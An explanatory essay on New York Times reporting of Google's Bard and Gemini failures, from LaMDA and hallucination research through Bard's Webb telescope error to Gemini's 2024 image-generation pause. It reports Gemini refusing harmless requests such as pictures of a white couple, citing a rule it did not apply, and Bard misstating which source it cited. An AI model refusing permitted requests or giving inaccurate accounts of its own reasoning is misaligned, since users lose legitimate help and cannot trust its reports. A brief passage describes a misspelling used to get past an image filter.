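# The New York Times on Google's Bard and Gemini Failures

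## What the Times reported about Google before Bard

Bard was a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in written sentences. Google announced it on February 6, 2023 and renamed it Gemini a year later. The New York Times covered the product's public failures under both names. Bard gave a wrong answer in its own launch advertisement, and in February 2024 Gemini drew historically false pictures of people until Google switched the function off. The Times had also been reporting on Google's position since December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that alarmed Google. Two of those earlier articles provide most of the background to the failures, but following them requires some idea of how a chatbot works and why it can state falsehoods.

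### Language models and hallucination

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The finished model answers a question by predicting one token after another. Google built LaMDA, the model on which Bard first ran, in this way. According to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the largest version had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web pages.

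This training rewards likely text, and a likely sentence can be false. Thoppilan and colleagues gave the example of a model that is given the opening of a news article and continues it in a brisk journalistic style, with confident statements that have no connection to any trustworthy source. Researchers call a false statement produced as fluently as a true one a hallucination. Metz (2022), in *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?*, explained the term to Times readers on December 10 with an example from LaMDA. A data scientist, Aaron Margolis, had asked LaMDA to chat as Mark Twain, and it produced a story in which Twain worked for the jeans maker Levi Strauss in San Francisco. The two men lived there at the same time, but Twain never worked for Strauss.

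Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, later gave a statistical account of the problem. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays follow none. For each person there are 364 wrong dates as plausible as the right one, and a model that saw the right one at most once in training has almost no basis for choosing it. Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on these errors. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from training should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

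A model could answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. The tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Hallucination persists in current models, though the best show little of it. On one test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, and the next lowest is 11 percent.

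### Google's reluctance to release LaMDA

Google showed LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the public. Google researchers Thoppilan and colleagues had human raters check, over 784 turns of conversation, whether the factual claims in LaMDA's replies could be traced to a known source. After further training on examples that people had labeled or corrected, LaMDA could consult a search tool before replying, and 73.2 percent of its factual replies passed. The rest were not necessarily false, but people with the same search tool did far better on this measure.

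In one exchange in the paper, the basic model was asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne and drafted a reply in which she had inspired the painter Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The search step found no support for the claim, and the final reply replaced it with a sourced remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

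In August 2022 Google opened a limited version of LaMDA to some consumers through an experimental app, AI Test Kitchen. ChatGPT then passed a million users within six days of its release, Fortune (2022) reported, and Google's staff began to ask why their company had waited. At an all-hands meeting in December, an employee asked whether LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google needed to be "bold and responsible", according to the CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022).

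The same report includes a warning that illustrates Dean's point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told ChatGPT's users that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". OpenAI could give that warning, but Google could hardly attach it to its main product, which people use to look things up.

The Washington Post reported further reasons for caution in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (January 27, 2023; reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer), for which it interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. A search results page lets users choose among many links, but a chatbot gives one answer, and a former Google researcher said the company did not want to be responsible for that answer. A single answer could also increase Google's liability if it was harmful or plagiarized. Some employees were impatient with this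 caution. They had sent memos for years proposing chat functions in search, and thought fear of bad publicity was keeping good technology off the market.

Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought Google was slow because it had no business incentive strong enough to justify risking its reputation. If she is right, ChatGPT's threat to search was enough to make Google move faster, even if nobody's opinion about the safety of chatbots had changed.

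### December 21, 2022: the code red

That threat is the subject of *A New Chat Bot Is a "Code Red" for Google's Search Business*, by the Times reporters Grant and Metz. They wrote that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red", which the reporters likened to pulling the fire alarm. A memo and an audio recording that the Times had obtained showed that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous Google groups to respond to ChatGPT.

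Grant and Metz also reported that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products before a company conference expected in May. Google had also ordered employees to build tools that create artwork and other images, where OpenAI already had a popular product, DALL-E. These details directly follow the mention of the memo and recording, so they probably come from the same material, though the wording does not confirm it. A trust and safety department normally works to limit harm, but its staff may have been reassigned either to build the new products or to clear them for release. One unnamed executive called the efforts "make or break" for Google's future.

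Grant and Metz themselves argued, without citing a document, that chatbots could turn people against Google and damage its brand because they blend fiction with fact and can produce biased or hateful language. Their argument agrees with what Dean had told staff, and the LaMDA measurements partly support it.

The advertising problem would remain even if Google's chatbot never made a mistake. Digital advertising supplied more than 80 percent of Google's revenue in 2021. Much of that money comes from ads that users click in search results, and a complete answer gives them less reason to click. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told the Times that if Google answered every question perfectly, "you won't click on any ads." Google could avoid the loss by withholding such answers, but a rival with no search ads to protect might then supply them.

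The revenue share comes from Google's accounts, but the prediction is an outside expert's, and the experts who pressed it hardest had a commercial interest in it. Awadallah ran Vectara, a start-up building similar technology. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who welcomed the prospect of more competition, had once overseen Google's advertising and now ran Neeva, a rival search engine. Both knew Google from working there, but they were hardly neutral. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, was calmer, calling Google Search "fairly conservative" and careful not to spoil a system that worked. The following week, Communications of the ACM's *Is ChatGPT Really a ‘Code Red’ for Google Search?* questioned the article's central phrase, which had already spread widely on Twitter.

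Nearly four years on, the strong form of Awadallah's prediction looks wrong. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives revenue from search and related services of $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 12 percent from a year earlier, out of $127.58 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that clicks on ads also rose, by 8 percent. A weaker form of the prediction, that the average search now yields fewer ad clicks, may still be true. Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but the published totals do not show whether searches grew faster than clicks. The fear was still reasonable in December 2022, when nobody at Google could know how it would turn out.

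### January 20, 2023: the founders and the slides

A month later, Grant (2023) reported in *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that Google's founders had returned to take part in the response. Page and Brin had left their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022, at Pichai's invitation, they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the company's AI product strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search. Grant's account relies entirely on two unnamed people who knew of the meetings and were not allowed to discuss them.

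In December, Grant and Metz wrote that "Google's management" had declared the code red. In January, Grant wrote that Pichai had declared it. Pichai later denied declaring it, which contradicts the January wording but not the December wording. In the versions that newspapers reprinted, neither sentence cites a source.

Grant had firmer evidence for Google's plans, from a slide presentation that the Times had reviewed, supplemented by two unnamed people. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The slides also showed that the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives including Dean and the chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. The panel reviewed plans for an image generator and editor called Image Generation Studio and for a third version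 of AI Test Kitchen. Other projects in the presentation included a tool for summarizing videos, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and several programs for writing code. Much of this had little to do with chatbots, so the hurry Grant described went beyond trying to copy ChatGPT.

In the presentation, Google's priorities for the chatbot search demonstration were to get facts right, ensure safety and get rid of misinformation. Other products had what Grant called a lower bar: Google would try to curb, rather than prevent, hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation, for instance by blocking certain words. The division makes sense given what Dean had said about reputation, since people take a search result, unlike a phone wallpaper, as Google's word on a question. Google named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, but not false answers.

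Other publications credited the Times with reporting that Google had created a "green lane" for faster review. The Washington Post, citing the Times, wrote that Google had "proposed" one, which understates the report. According to the text reprinted in the Khaleej Times, Google had "established" the Green Lane, a fast track that pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Teams developing AI would also get ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Grant attributed the faster approvals and the recalibration to the slide presentation, and the sentence on the Green Lane appears between those two statements. The Deccan Herald reprint omits the whole passage, so anyone who checked only that version would wrongly conclude that the Times never reported the Green Lane.

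Google has published an outline of its ordinary review process. Reviewers identify which of the company's AI principles apply, assess the scale of possible benefits and harms, consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and decide whether the project should go ahead. A council of senior executives handles cases that might affect several products. A fast track could include all these steps, but "recalibrate" refers to how much risk Google would accept, not how quickly it would decide. The word is the strongest documentary evidence from before Bard that Google meant to loosen its caution.

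Google also admitted in the presentation that its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content performed worse than OpenAI's in every category, based on figures OpenAI had published. Google's spokesperson, Lily Lin, told the Times that the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe" and looked forward to sharing more "experiences" outside the company soon. Google announced Bard 17 days after the article appeared.

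## Bard's wrong answer about the Webb telescope, February 2023

Pichai announced Bard in a blog post on Monday, February 6, 2023. A small private group would test it first, and the public would get it within weeks. The Times covered the announcement that day in an article available in The Spokesman-Review as *Google answers ChatGPT with its own chatbot*. Google told The Times that Bard would run on a "lighter weight" version of LaMDA, which cost less to operate. The Times also warned that chatbots "cannot distinguish between fact and fiction". An advertisement that Google published the same day showed Bard giving a wrong answer about the Webb telescope.

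### The advertisement and its error

The advertisement was a short GIF of Bard answering a question. Google put it in the blog post and in a tweet dated February 6, which Information Age reproduced. In the tweet, Google called Bard "a launchpad for curiosity" that could help simplify complex topics.

In the GIF, a user asks which new discoveries by NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to tell a 9-year-old about, and Bard gives three. The first two concern "green pea" galaxies and galaxies more than 13 billion years old, according to Gizmodo's *Google Bungles AI Reveal With Incorrect Webb Telescope Facts*. The third, as quoted in The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023), is that Webb took "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

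The third point was wrong. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope, in Chile, took the first such picture in 2004. Astronomers confirmed in 2005 that the object was a planet, according to *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023). Webb did not launch until 2021.

Bard's claim likely came from news of Webb's own first picture of a planet outside our solar system. On September 1, 2022, NASA (2022) published a blog post under the headline "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". Without the word "its", which limits the claim to Webb, the headline almost matches Bard's statement, and a system that predicts likely text could easily lose the distinction. The full post contradicts Bard's claim, because NASA added that the Hubble telescope had captured such images before and that astronomers had discovered this planet with the Very Large Telescope in 2017.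 Still, this explanation is an inference from similar wording. Google gave no cause in its public statement about the error, and other pages about Webb's picture could have misled the model in the same way.

Astronomers noticed the error first. Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* reproduced a February 7 tweet in which the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay corrected the claim and named the 2004 observation. Bruce Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, suggested on Twitter that Google find a better example. He had photographed a planet outside the solar system 14 years before Webb's launch. Reuters published its report on Wednesday, February 8. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, its reporters Coulter and Bensinger wrote that Reuters was the first to point out the error, which can be true only among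 news organizations. The Verge credited both Reuters and New Scientist, and it is unclear which was earlier.

Windows Central also pointed out that an ordinary Google search returned the right answer. Whoever approved the advertisement could have caught the error that way, so it was partly a failure of basic fact-checking. Google already had enough reason to check, given LaMDA's results in the company's own sourcing test.

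Accounts conflict on where the error appeared. *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*, on Space.com, places it in a livestreamed event on Tuesday as well as in the blog post and the tweet. Other outlets wrote of an error in a "demo", which a reader could take to mean Google's presentation in Paris on Wednesday. The dates show that the error was in the advertisement, because Google posted the GIF on Monday and Tremblay corrected it on Tuesday, before the Paris event began. NPR's reporter Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, wrote that the advertisement ran only hours before the Paris event. Olson probably confused the advertisement's publication with the discovery of the error, since Coulter, in an earlier version of the Reuters story, reported that the error "was spotted" hours before the event.

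### Microsoft's event and the Paris presentation

On Tuesday, between the advertisement and the Paris event, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, did not think the timing was a coincidence. In Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, he wrote that Google's blog post and event "bracketed" Microsoft's announcement, and that an actual product from Google would be nice. Microsoft's product was available to a limited number of users, with a disclaimer that "surprises and mistakes are possible" and advice to check the facts.

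In Paris, the senior executive Prabhakar Raghavan told the audience that with generative AI "the only limit to search will be your imagination", Coulter reported. But the presentation focused on visual tools for search and maps, with less about Bard than many had expected, according to BGR's *Bard, Google's New AI Chatbot, Gave The Wrong Answer*. Google did not explain how or when Bard would become part of search. One live demonstration failed because the phone it needed was missing, Gizmodo reported, and Google removed the video from its YouTube page straight after the event. James Vincent of The Verge, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Bard Flubs Answer in Marketing Materials*, thought Google's features "pale in comparison" with Microsoft's.

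### The "$100 billion mistake"

The Times mentioned the error the next day in its business newsletter, DealBook. *Iger's plan* (2023) opened with the news that "Alphabet's chatbot errs" and that the stock "nosedives". On Friday the paper's technology podcast, Hard Fork, released *Bing's Revenge + Google's AI Faceplant* (2023), whose description blamed "a disastrous preview of Bard" for a 7 percent slide in the shares. No Times news article devoted to the error has surfaced from those days, though one may exist.

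Both items tied Google's embarrassment to its share price, as most of the press did. The usual figure for the fall in market value was $100 billion, which is about right. Alphabet's shares closed at about $108 on Tuesday. On Wednesday they fell as low as $98.04, down 8.9 percent, according to Business Insider's *Alphabet slides 9%* (2023). They closed down 7.7 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023).

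Bove put the company's market value in the previous week at $1.35 trillion. A fall of 7.7 percent from that value is $104 billion, and a fall of 8.9 percent is $120 billion. The commonly cited loss of $100 billion therefore matches the closing price, but the 9 percent often cited with it was the fall at the day's low. The starting value is approximate, but Bove's midday figures give a similar result. Bove gave a value of $1.27 trillion after a fall of nearly 8 percent, which implies about $1.38 trillion on Tuesday and a closing loss of $106 billion.

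Several reports on the mistake got these numbers wrong. Olson wrote that the shares had balanced out by the close, which Bloomberg's figure contradicts. Coulter and Bensinger had called them "roughly flat" in after-hours trading, which probably meant they barely moved after the market closed. Gizmodo gave the loss as $100 million, a thousand times too small.

Alphabet fell by as much as another 5.1 percent during Thursday, and Bloomberg put the two-day loss at about $170 billion. KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* put Thursday's fall at just over 4 percent and the total loss at $160 billion. The shares had gained 15 percent in 2023 before the drop, so they were still up about 6 percent for the year at Wednesday's close.

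It is much less certain that the mistake caused the loss. Coulter and Bensinger named two causes in their opening sentence, the wrong answer and a company event that "failed to dazzle", and wrote that the two together fed worries about Microsoft. The Reuters report and the Paris event came within hours of each other, so a daily share price cannot distinguish their effects.

Microsoft's shares rose 4.2 percent on Tuesday and around 3 percent on Wednesday, even though the new Bing relied on the same kind of model as Bard. If investors had concluded from Bard's answer that chatbots were too unreliable for search, Microsoft's shares should have suffered too. Investors seem to have been asking which company would win. Bloomberg noted that Alphabet had lost only 2.8 percent the day after it reported disappointing earnings, which were a far more direct sign of how the business was doing.

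A wrong fact about a telescope costs Google almost nothing in itself, but it could matter to investors as a sign that the company was behind and hurrying. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up in search and that this had led to a rushed announcement and a wrong answer. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both Google and Microsoft, thought the alarm might be overblown and called Bing "a far, far cry away" from Google's search. On this evidence, the error probably helped set off the fall in Google's share price, but fear of Microsoft better explains the size of the fall. Calling the error a $100 billion mistake wrongly attributes the whole loss to it.

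### Pichai's messages and the employees' complaints

After the advertisement came out, Google spokesperson Jane Park told The Verge that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process". She said Google was starting that process that week with a program of "trusted testers" from outside the company.

Pichai's plan to have Google's staff test Bard predated the Reuters report of the error. On Tuesday morning, a day before that report, DealBook's *Chat battle* (2023) quoted an internal memo that CNBC had reviewed. "Next week, we'll be enlisting every Googler to help shape Bard", Pichai wrote, through a company-wide "dogfood", the industry's term for trying out one's own product. The following week he asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard.

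CNBC reported that employees had filled Memegen, an internal forum for jokes and images, with criticism of the launch. Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard* quoted the phrase "rushed, botched, and un-Googley" from CNBC's report. In another post, quoted in Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023), an employee told Pichai that "the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic". Alphabet had announced 12,000 job cuts in January, so some of the anger was about more than Bard. One post was closer to the investors' view: "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us." The posts do not show how many employees agreed with them, or whether their writers knew how the launch had been prepared.

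Pichai heard the complaints in person at an all-hands meeting on March 2. CNBC obtained the audio, and *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) summarized its report. One employee called the first public demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that Bard had not launched and that Google was still testing it. This was true but did not explain how a false answer had got into an advertisement.

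Krawczyk was asked why search should be the technology's first big application, when language models are "not good at ensuring their text is fact-based" and search is about finding true information. He answered that "Bard is not search" and called it a creative companion, though Google could not stop people from using it like search. Yet on February 6 Pichai had announced AI summaries for the search engine in the same post as Bard, and two days later Raghavan had presented the technology in Paris as the future of search. When another employee described the launch of AI products as a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Pichai rejected the premise and said that Google had been working on AI for a long time, which does not rule out that it hurried this announcement.

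On March 21, the day Bard opened to some of the public, Pichai wrote to staff that "Things will go wrong", according to a CNBC report relayed by Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. About 80,000 employees and 10,000 trusted testers had tried Bard by then. Google had promised in February that testing would hold Bard's answers to a "high bar". Pichai's warning six weeks later was more realistic for a system of this kind.

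### The March release and the Times's first review

Google gradually admitted users to Bard from a waitlist in the United States and Britain. Grant and Metz covered the release for the Times on March 21 in *Google Releases Bard, Its Competitor in the Race to Create A.I. Chatbots*. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, the Times reported that Google considered Bard a complement to its search engine and would refine it after seeing how people used it.

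The Times also published a short guide to Bard, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *What Google Bard can do and what it can't*. The reprint has no byline, but Smithsonian magazine attributed its findings to Metz. Bard now ran separately from search, under a notice that it "won't always get it right". Metz judged it more cautious than ChatGPT, based on a few direct comparisons. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked both chatbots about his relationship to Eli Etzioni. ChatGPT answered correctly that they were father and son, while Bard replied that its knowledge of this person was limited. Bard also declined to list websites about the latest cancer research, whereas ChatGPT would supply a list and invent some of the addresses.

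Eli Collins, a Google vice president of research, told the Times that Bard often refused to answer questions about specific people because it might generate false information about them. It also tended to avoid medical, legal and financial advice. These refusals prevent some hallucinations but also some correct answers, as with the Etzioni question.

But Bard was not consistently cautious. In one answer it called the American Revolution the most important moment in American history and cited a blog named "Pix Style Me", written in a mix of English and Chinese and decorated with cartoon cats. When asked why it had chosen that source, Bard said it had cited Wikipedia. Prakash reported that on the day of the release, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked Bard about the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Bard replied that it hoped the court would break up the company's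 monopoly. A Google spokesperson said that Bard should not endorse a particular viewpoint on subjective topics.

Other reviewers nevertheless had much the same impression as Metz. An Associated Press reporter, in a test published by Fortune (2023), found Bard "deliberately tame most of the time". Reporters at The Verge could not get it to give instructions for making mustard gas at home, and it refused a Bloomberg reporter's request to write as a conspiracy theorist about the Sandy Hook school shooting. One Google employee who had tested Bard called it "definitely more dull".

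## Gemini's images of people, February 2024

On February 1, 2024, Google added image generation to Bard. Users typed a description, and Google's Imagen 2 model made the picture. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that this brought Bard level with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which already made images with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8 and two weeks later stopped it from making pictures of people, because users had shown that it inaccurately depicted people of color in some historical scenes and often would not draw white people.

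### From the first complaints to the pause

On February 20, a user wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, in a post reproduced in Creative Bloq's *Google Gemini's diversity debacle is the weirdest AI incident yet*. Other users posted pictures of America's founding fathers and the pope as people of color. On February 21, a user posting as John L. shared similar pictures of German soldiers from 1943, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*.

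Google responded on X that afternoon. It admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to improve them immediately. Google said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world used Gemini, but that here it was "missing the mark". Google expressed no regret in the statement and did not mention the refusals to draw white people, although The Verge, in a report that Downes.ca reposted, described the statement as an apology.

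On the morning of Thursday, February 22, Google announced in a post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, that it would "pause the image generation of people" and release an improved version soon. The announcement covered only pictures of people, though Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* described it as a suspension of the image tools altogether.

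### The two faults Google described

Google explained the failure on Friday, February 23, in a blog post by Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive who had presented its search plans in Paris a year earlier. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologized on the company's behalf and described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless requests.

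The German soldiers illustrate the missing exception. The user told the Times that Gemini at first refused to draw a German soldier in 1943. He then asked for a "1943 German Solidier", a misspelling that Engadget explained was meant to get past the filters that blocked Nazi images. Gemini returned what appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform.

The request for a German soldier of 1943 did not mention race, but neither does a request for someone walking a dog, which Raghavan gave as an example of when users may want variety. A dog walker could be anyone, whereas the date and nationality largely determine what the soldier looked like. Tuning that responds only to the absence of a stated race will treat the two requests alike. The soldier picture resulted from a failed filter as well as faulty tuning, but this does little to excuse Google, since users got inaccurate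 images of the founding fathers without having to get around a filter.

Gemini was excessively cautious when users asked for a white couple. It drew Chinese and Black couples on request, but for a white couple it replied that, to avoid harmful stereotypes, it could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones". Gemini cannot have been following that rule, or it would have refused the other couples too. A language model generates its stated reasons the same way it generates other text, so they are poor evidence of why it refused.

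Raghavan's account explains this case less well. A model that had simply grown more cautious should have refused all three couples, or refused at random. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", and gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as a request that should work. But he did not explain why the caution affected requests for white people so heavily, or how the model had changed over time. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* reasonably called the post a "partial explanation".

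Raghavan also wrote that hallucinations are a known problem with all language models. This was true but mostly irrelevant, because by Google's account the inaccurate images of soldiers came from an adjustment the company had made on purpose.

### Whether Google rewrote users' requests

Many outsiders believed that Gemini secretly rewrote users' requests. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, OpenAI's system had already done this, automatically adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to vary the faces in the results. If Gemini did the same, a request for a German soldier could have reached Imagen 2 as a request for an Asian German soldier, which Imagen 2 would then have drawn.

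In Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, Casey Newton gave two reasons why AI platforms in general do this rewriting. The first is that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it, so offering several kinds of people raises the chance of pleasing the user the first time. The second is that rewriting compensates for training data that lacks diversity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, pointed to what might have been the hidden instruction, with the caveat "If this is true". According to Shortform's episode summary, *The Miseducation of Google's A.I* (2024), the Times technology columnist Kevin Roose explained the technique on the paper's podcast The Daily.

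Raghavan did not mention rewriting prompts. He wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature. Strictly, tuning means changing the model, but an executive writing for the public could have used the word for either method. Rewriting is a likely explanation, because OpenAI had done it and the variety appeared so mechanically, but Google did not confirm it in any of its statements that month.

### Pichai's memo and the calls for his removal

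After the pictures were gone, users turned to Gemini's written answers. One answer equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. On February 25, the statistician Nate Silver posted that he had reproduced this kind of result. Silver called for Google to shut Gemini down.

Pichai wrote to employees on the evening of Tuesday, February 27. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) published the memo in full, and Google confirmed it. No Times news report on the memo has been found. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's text and image responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and that "we got it wrong". He went further than Google had the previous week, when it admitted to "inaccuracies" on Wednesday and to "embarrassing and wrong" images on Friday. But he did not say whom the bias favored or what caused it.

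In the memo, Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, "improved launch processes", and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into failing. The promise of better launch processes suggests he thought the existing ones had not worked. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024) repeated the promise of structural changes, which Pichai had not defined. In a later letter to Google, published by her office, Wyoming senator Cynthia Lummis complained that the company had still made no public statement about the text answers, which Pichai had admitted to only in the memo meant for his staff.

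Some critics called for Pichai's removal. Ben Thompson of Stratechery had at first accused Google of "abject timidity", meaning that it distorted its answers for fear of bad press. After seeing Gemini's written answers, he wrote that openly expressing such opinions was not timid, and that the problem was a company culture in which people felt entitled to tell users what to believe. He said Google should remove employees who used its products for a political program, and the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". The trade press also discussed Pichai's position, in articles such as ITPro's *Sundar Pichai could be on the ropes at Google*.

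The fall in Alphabet's share price was weaker evidence against Pichai than some of his critics thought. Shortform's summary of The Daily puts the fall at more than 4 percent, without giving the period. Mowshowitz looked at the price after trading resumed on Monday, February 26, found it down only 1.5 percent over five days, and concluded that the market did not think the incident "that big a deal". Both figures could be right if the shares had risen earlier in those five days. Both are well below the 7.7 percent Alphabet lost in one day after Bard's telescope error.

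### The Times's report and its critics

Grant covered the pause for the Times on February 22 in *Google Chatbot's A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms*, which the Bangkok Post reprinted. Grant opened by linking the images of the soldiers to fears that AI would worsen misinformation online and to the technology's difficulties with race. Grant then explained how the pictures were obtained by the user, who had exchanged messages with the Times but would not give his full name.

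The reprint covers the refusals to draw white people in the sixth of its 14 paragraphs. Grant described the contrast between the couples and quoted Gemini's reply from screenshots. Grant later wrote that social media users had "blasted the company for going too far", and quoted Thompson's post telling Google, "You straight up refuse to depict white people."

Between these passages Grant recalled older complaints that Google had the opposite problem. In 2015 Google Photos labeled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google then stopped the app from labeling anything as a gorilla, monkey or ape, including the animals themselves, and that block was still in place in 2024. Google also spent years assembling teams to reduce offensive results and worked to show more varied doctors and businesspeople in image searches. This history suggests a plausible motive for the tuning, though Grant did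 not claim that it caused the Gemini failure.

The article ends with a reminder that Bard had "stumbled" at its debut with inaccurate information about telescopes. The comparison makes Gemini's failure look like the second in a series. Both failures embarrassed Google publicly, but only Gemini's came from an adjustment Google had made to the model's behavior.

Mowshowitz thought Gemini's main fault was that it systematically refused to depict white people, and he attacked the Times for having "turned this around" into a story about unfairness to people of color, whom Gemini had portrayed as Nazis. He was sure this "was not an accident". The education blogger Joanne Jacobs made a similar point more drily, listing Gemini's other distortions, including its refusal to draw a European family, and remarking that the soldiers seemed to have been "a Botch Too Far".

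The criticism applies fairly to the headline and the opening, which don't mention the refusals. Someone who read only the excerpt on AllSides, a site that rates the political leanings of news outlets, would not learn of them. The rest of the article does not support the criticism. Grant reported the refusals plainly and gave the sharpest quotation to a man complaining about them. In the opening, Grant named misinformation as the harm, and did not argue anywhere in the reprinted text that the pictures wronged people of color.

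Other publications chose the same example as the Times. Variety's *Google Suspends AI Tool's Image Generation of People* (2024) also singles out the "Racially Diverse WWII-Era Nazi Soldiers" in its headline, and The Atlantic titled its article *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* (2024). The soldiers were the strangest of the pictures, which is enough to explain why several editors featured them.

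A columnist for Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, criticized the wider coverage, arguing that AI systems had often been racist toward Black people without causing an international scandal or leading a large company to apologize and stop making pictures of people. The columnist may well be right about the attention, but in the Google Photos case Google had already switched off a function over an insult to Black people, and it left that function off for far longer.

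In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, a Times opinion column of February 24, Douthat (2024) thought Gemini's written answers pointed to an "underlying worldview". He saw this as a deeper problem than Google programming its stock imagery for diversity and botching the historical cases. Gemini would reportedly write a case for having no children but not for having many, and it refused to give a recipe for foie gras but treated cannibalism as a moral gray area. Douthat called "woke A.I." a "technical description" of the product.

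Douthat argued that if chatbots remain a supercharged form of search, users can mock a slanted one and go elsewhere, but that the same slant becomes dangerous if their makers succeed in building something "nearly godlike". The Times also discussed the affair on its technology podcast Hard Fork and in the March 7 episode of The Daily, *The Miseducation of Google's A.I.* The show notes to that episode list Douthat's column as background reading under the label "From Opinion".

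### Political bias, overcorrection and haste

Others were blunter than Douthat about Google's motives. The lawyer Stewart Baker, introducing the podcast episode *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley* (2024), argued that the results were deliberate. A writer for Pirate Wires blamed what Google had trained the AI to do. Their best evidence is that the failures leaned one way. Gemini refused to depict white couples but not Black ones, and its written answers tended to favor the same side of American politics. The results were also easy to foresee. Silver pointed out that asking for Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", so even light testing should have exposed the fault.

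The individual screenshots are weaker evidence than the pattern. Mowshowitz found that Gemini sometimes refused a request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. When he asked the question about large families, he got a poor answer rather than a full refusal, though Google may have changed the system by then. He suspected that Google's staff didn't fully understand what the system was doing and didn't foresee how it would look.

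Google admitted wanting variety in Gemini's images of people, but nobody has documented an intention to falsify history or exclude white people. Reed Albergotti of Semafor wrote that, as he understood it, nobody at Google had set out to make Vikings Black or compare Musk with Hitler, and that the results came from a "failed attempt at instilling less bias."

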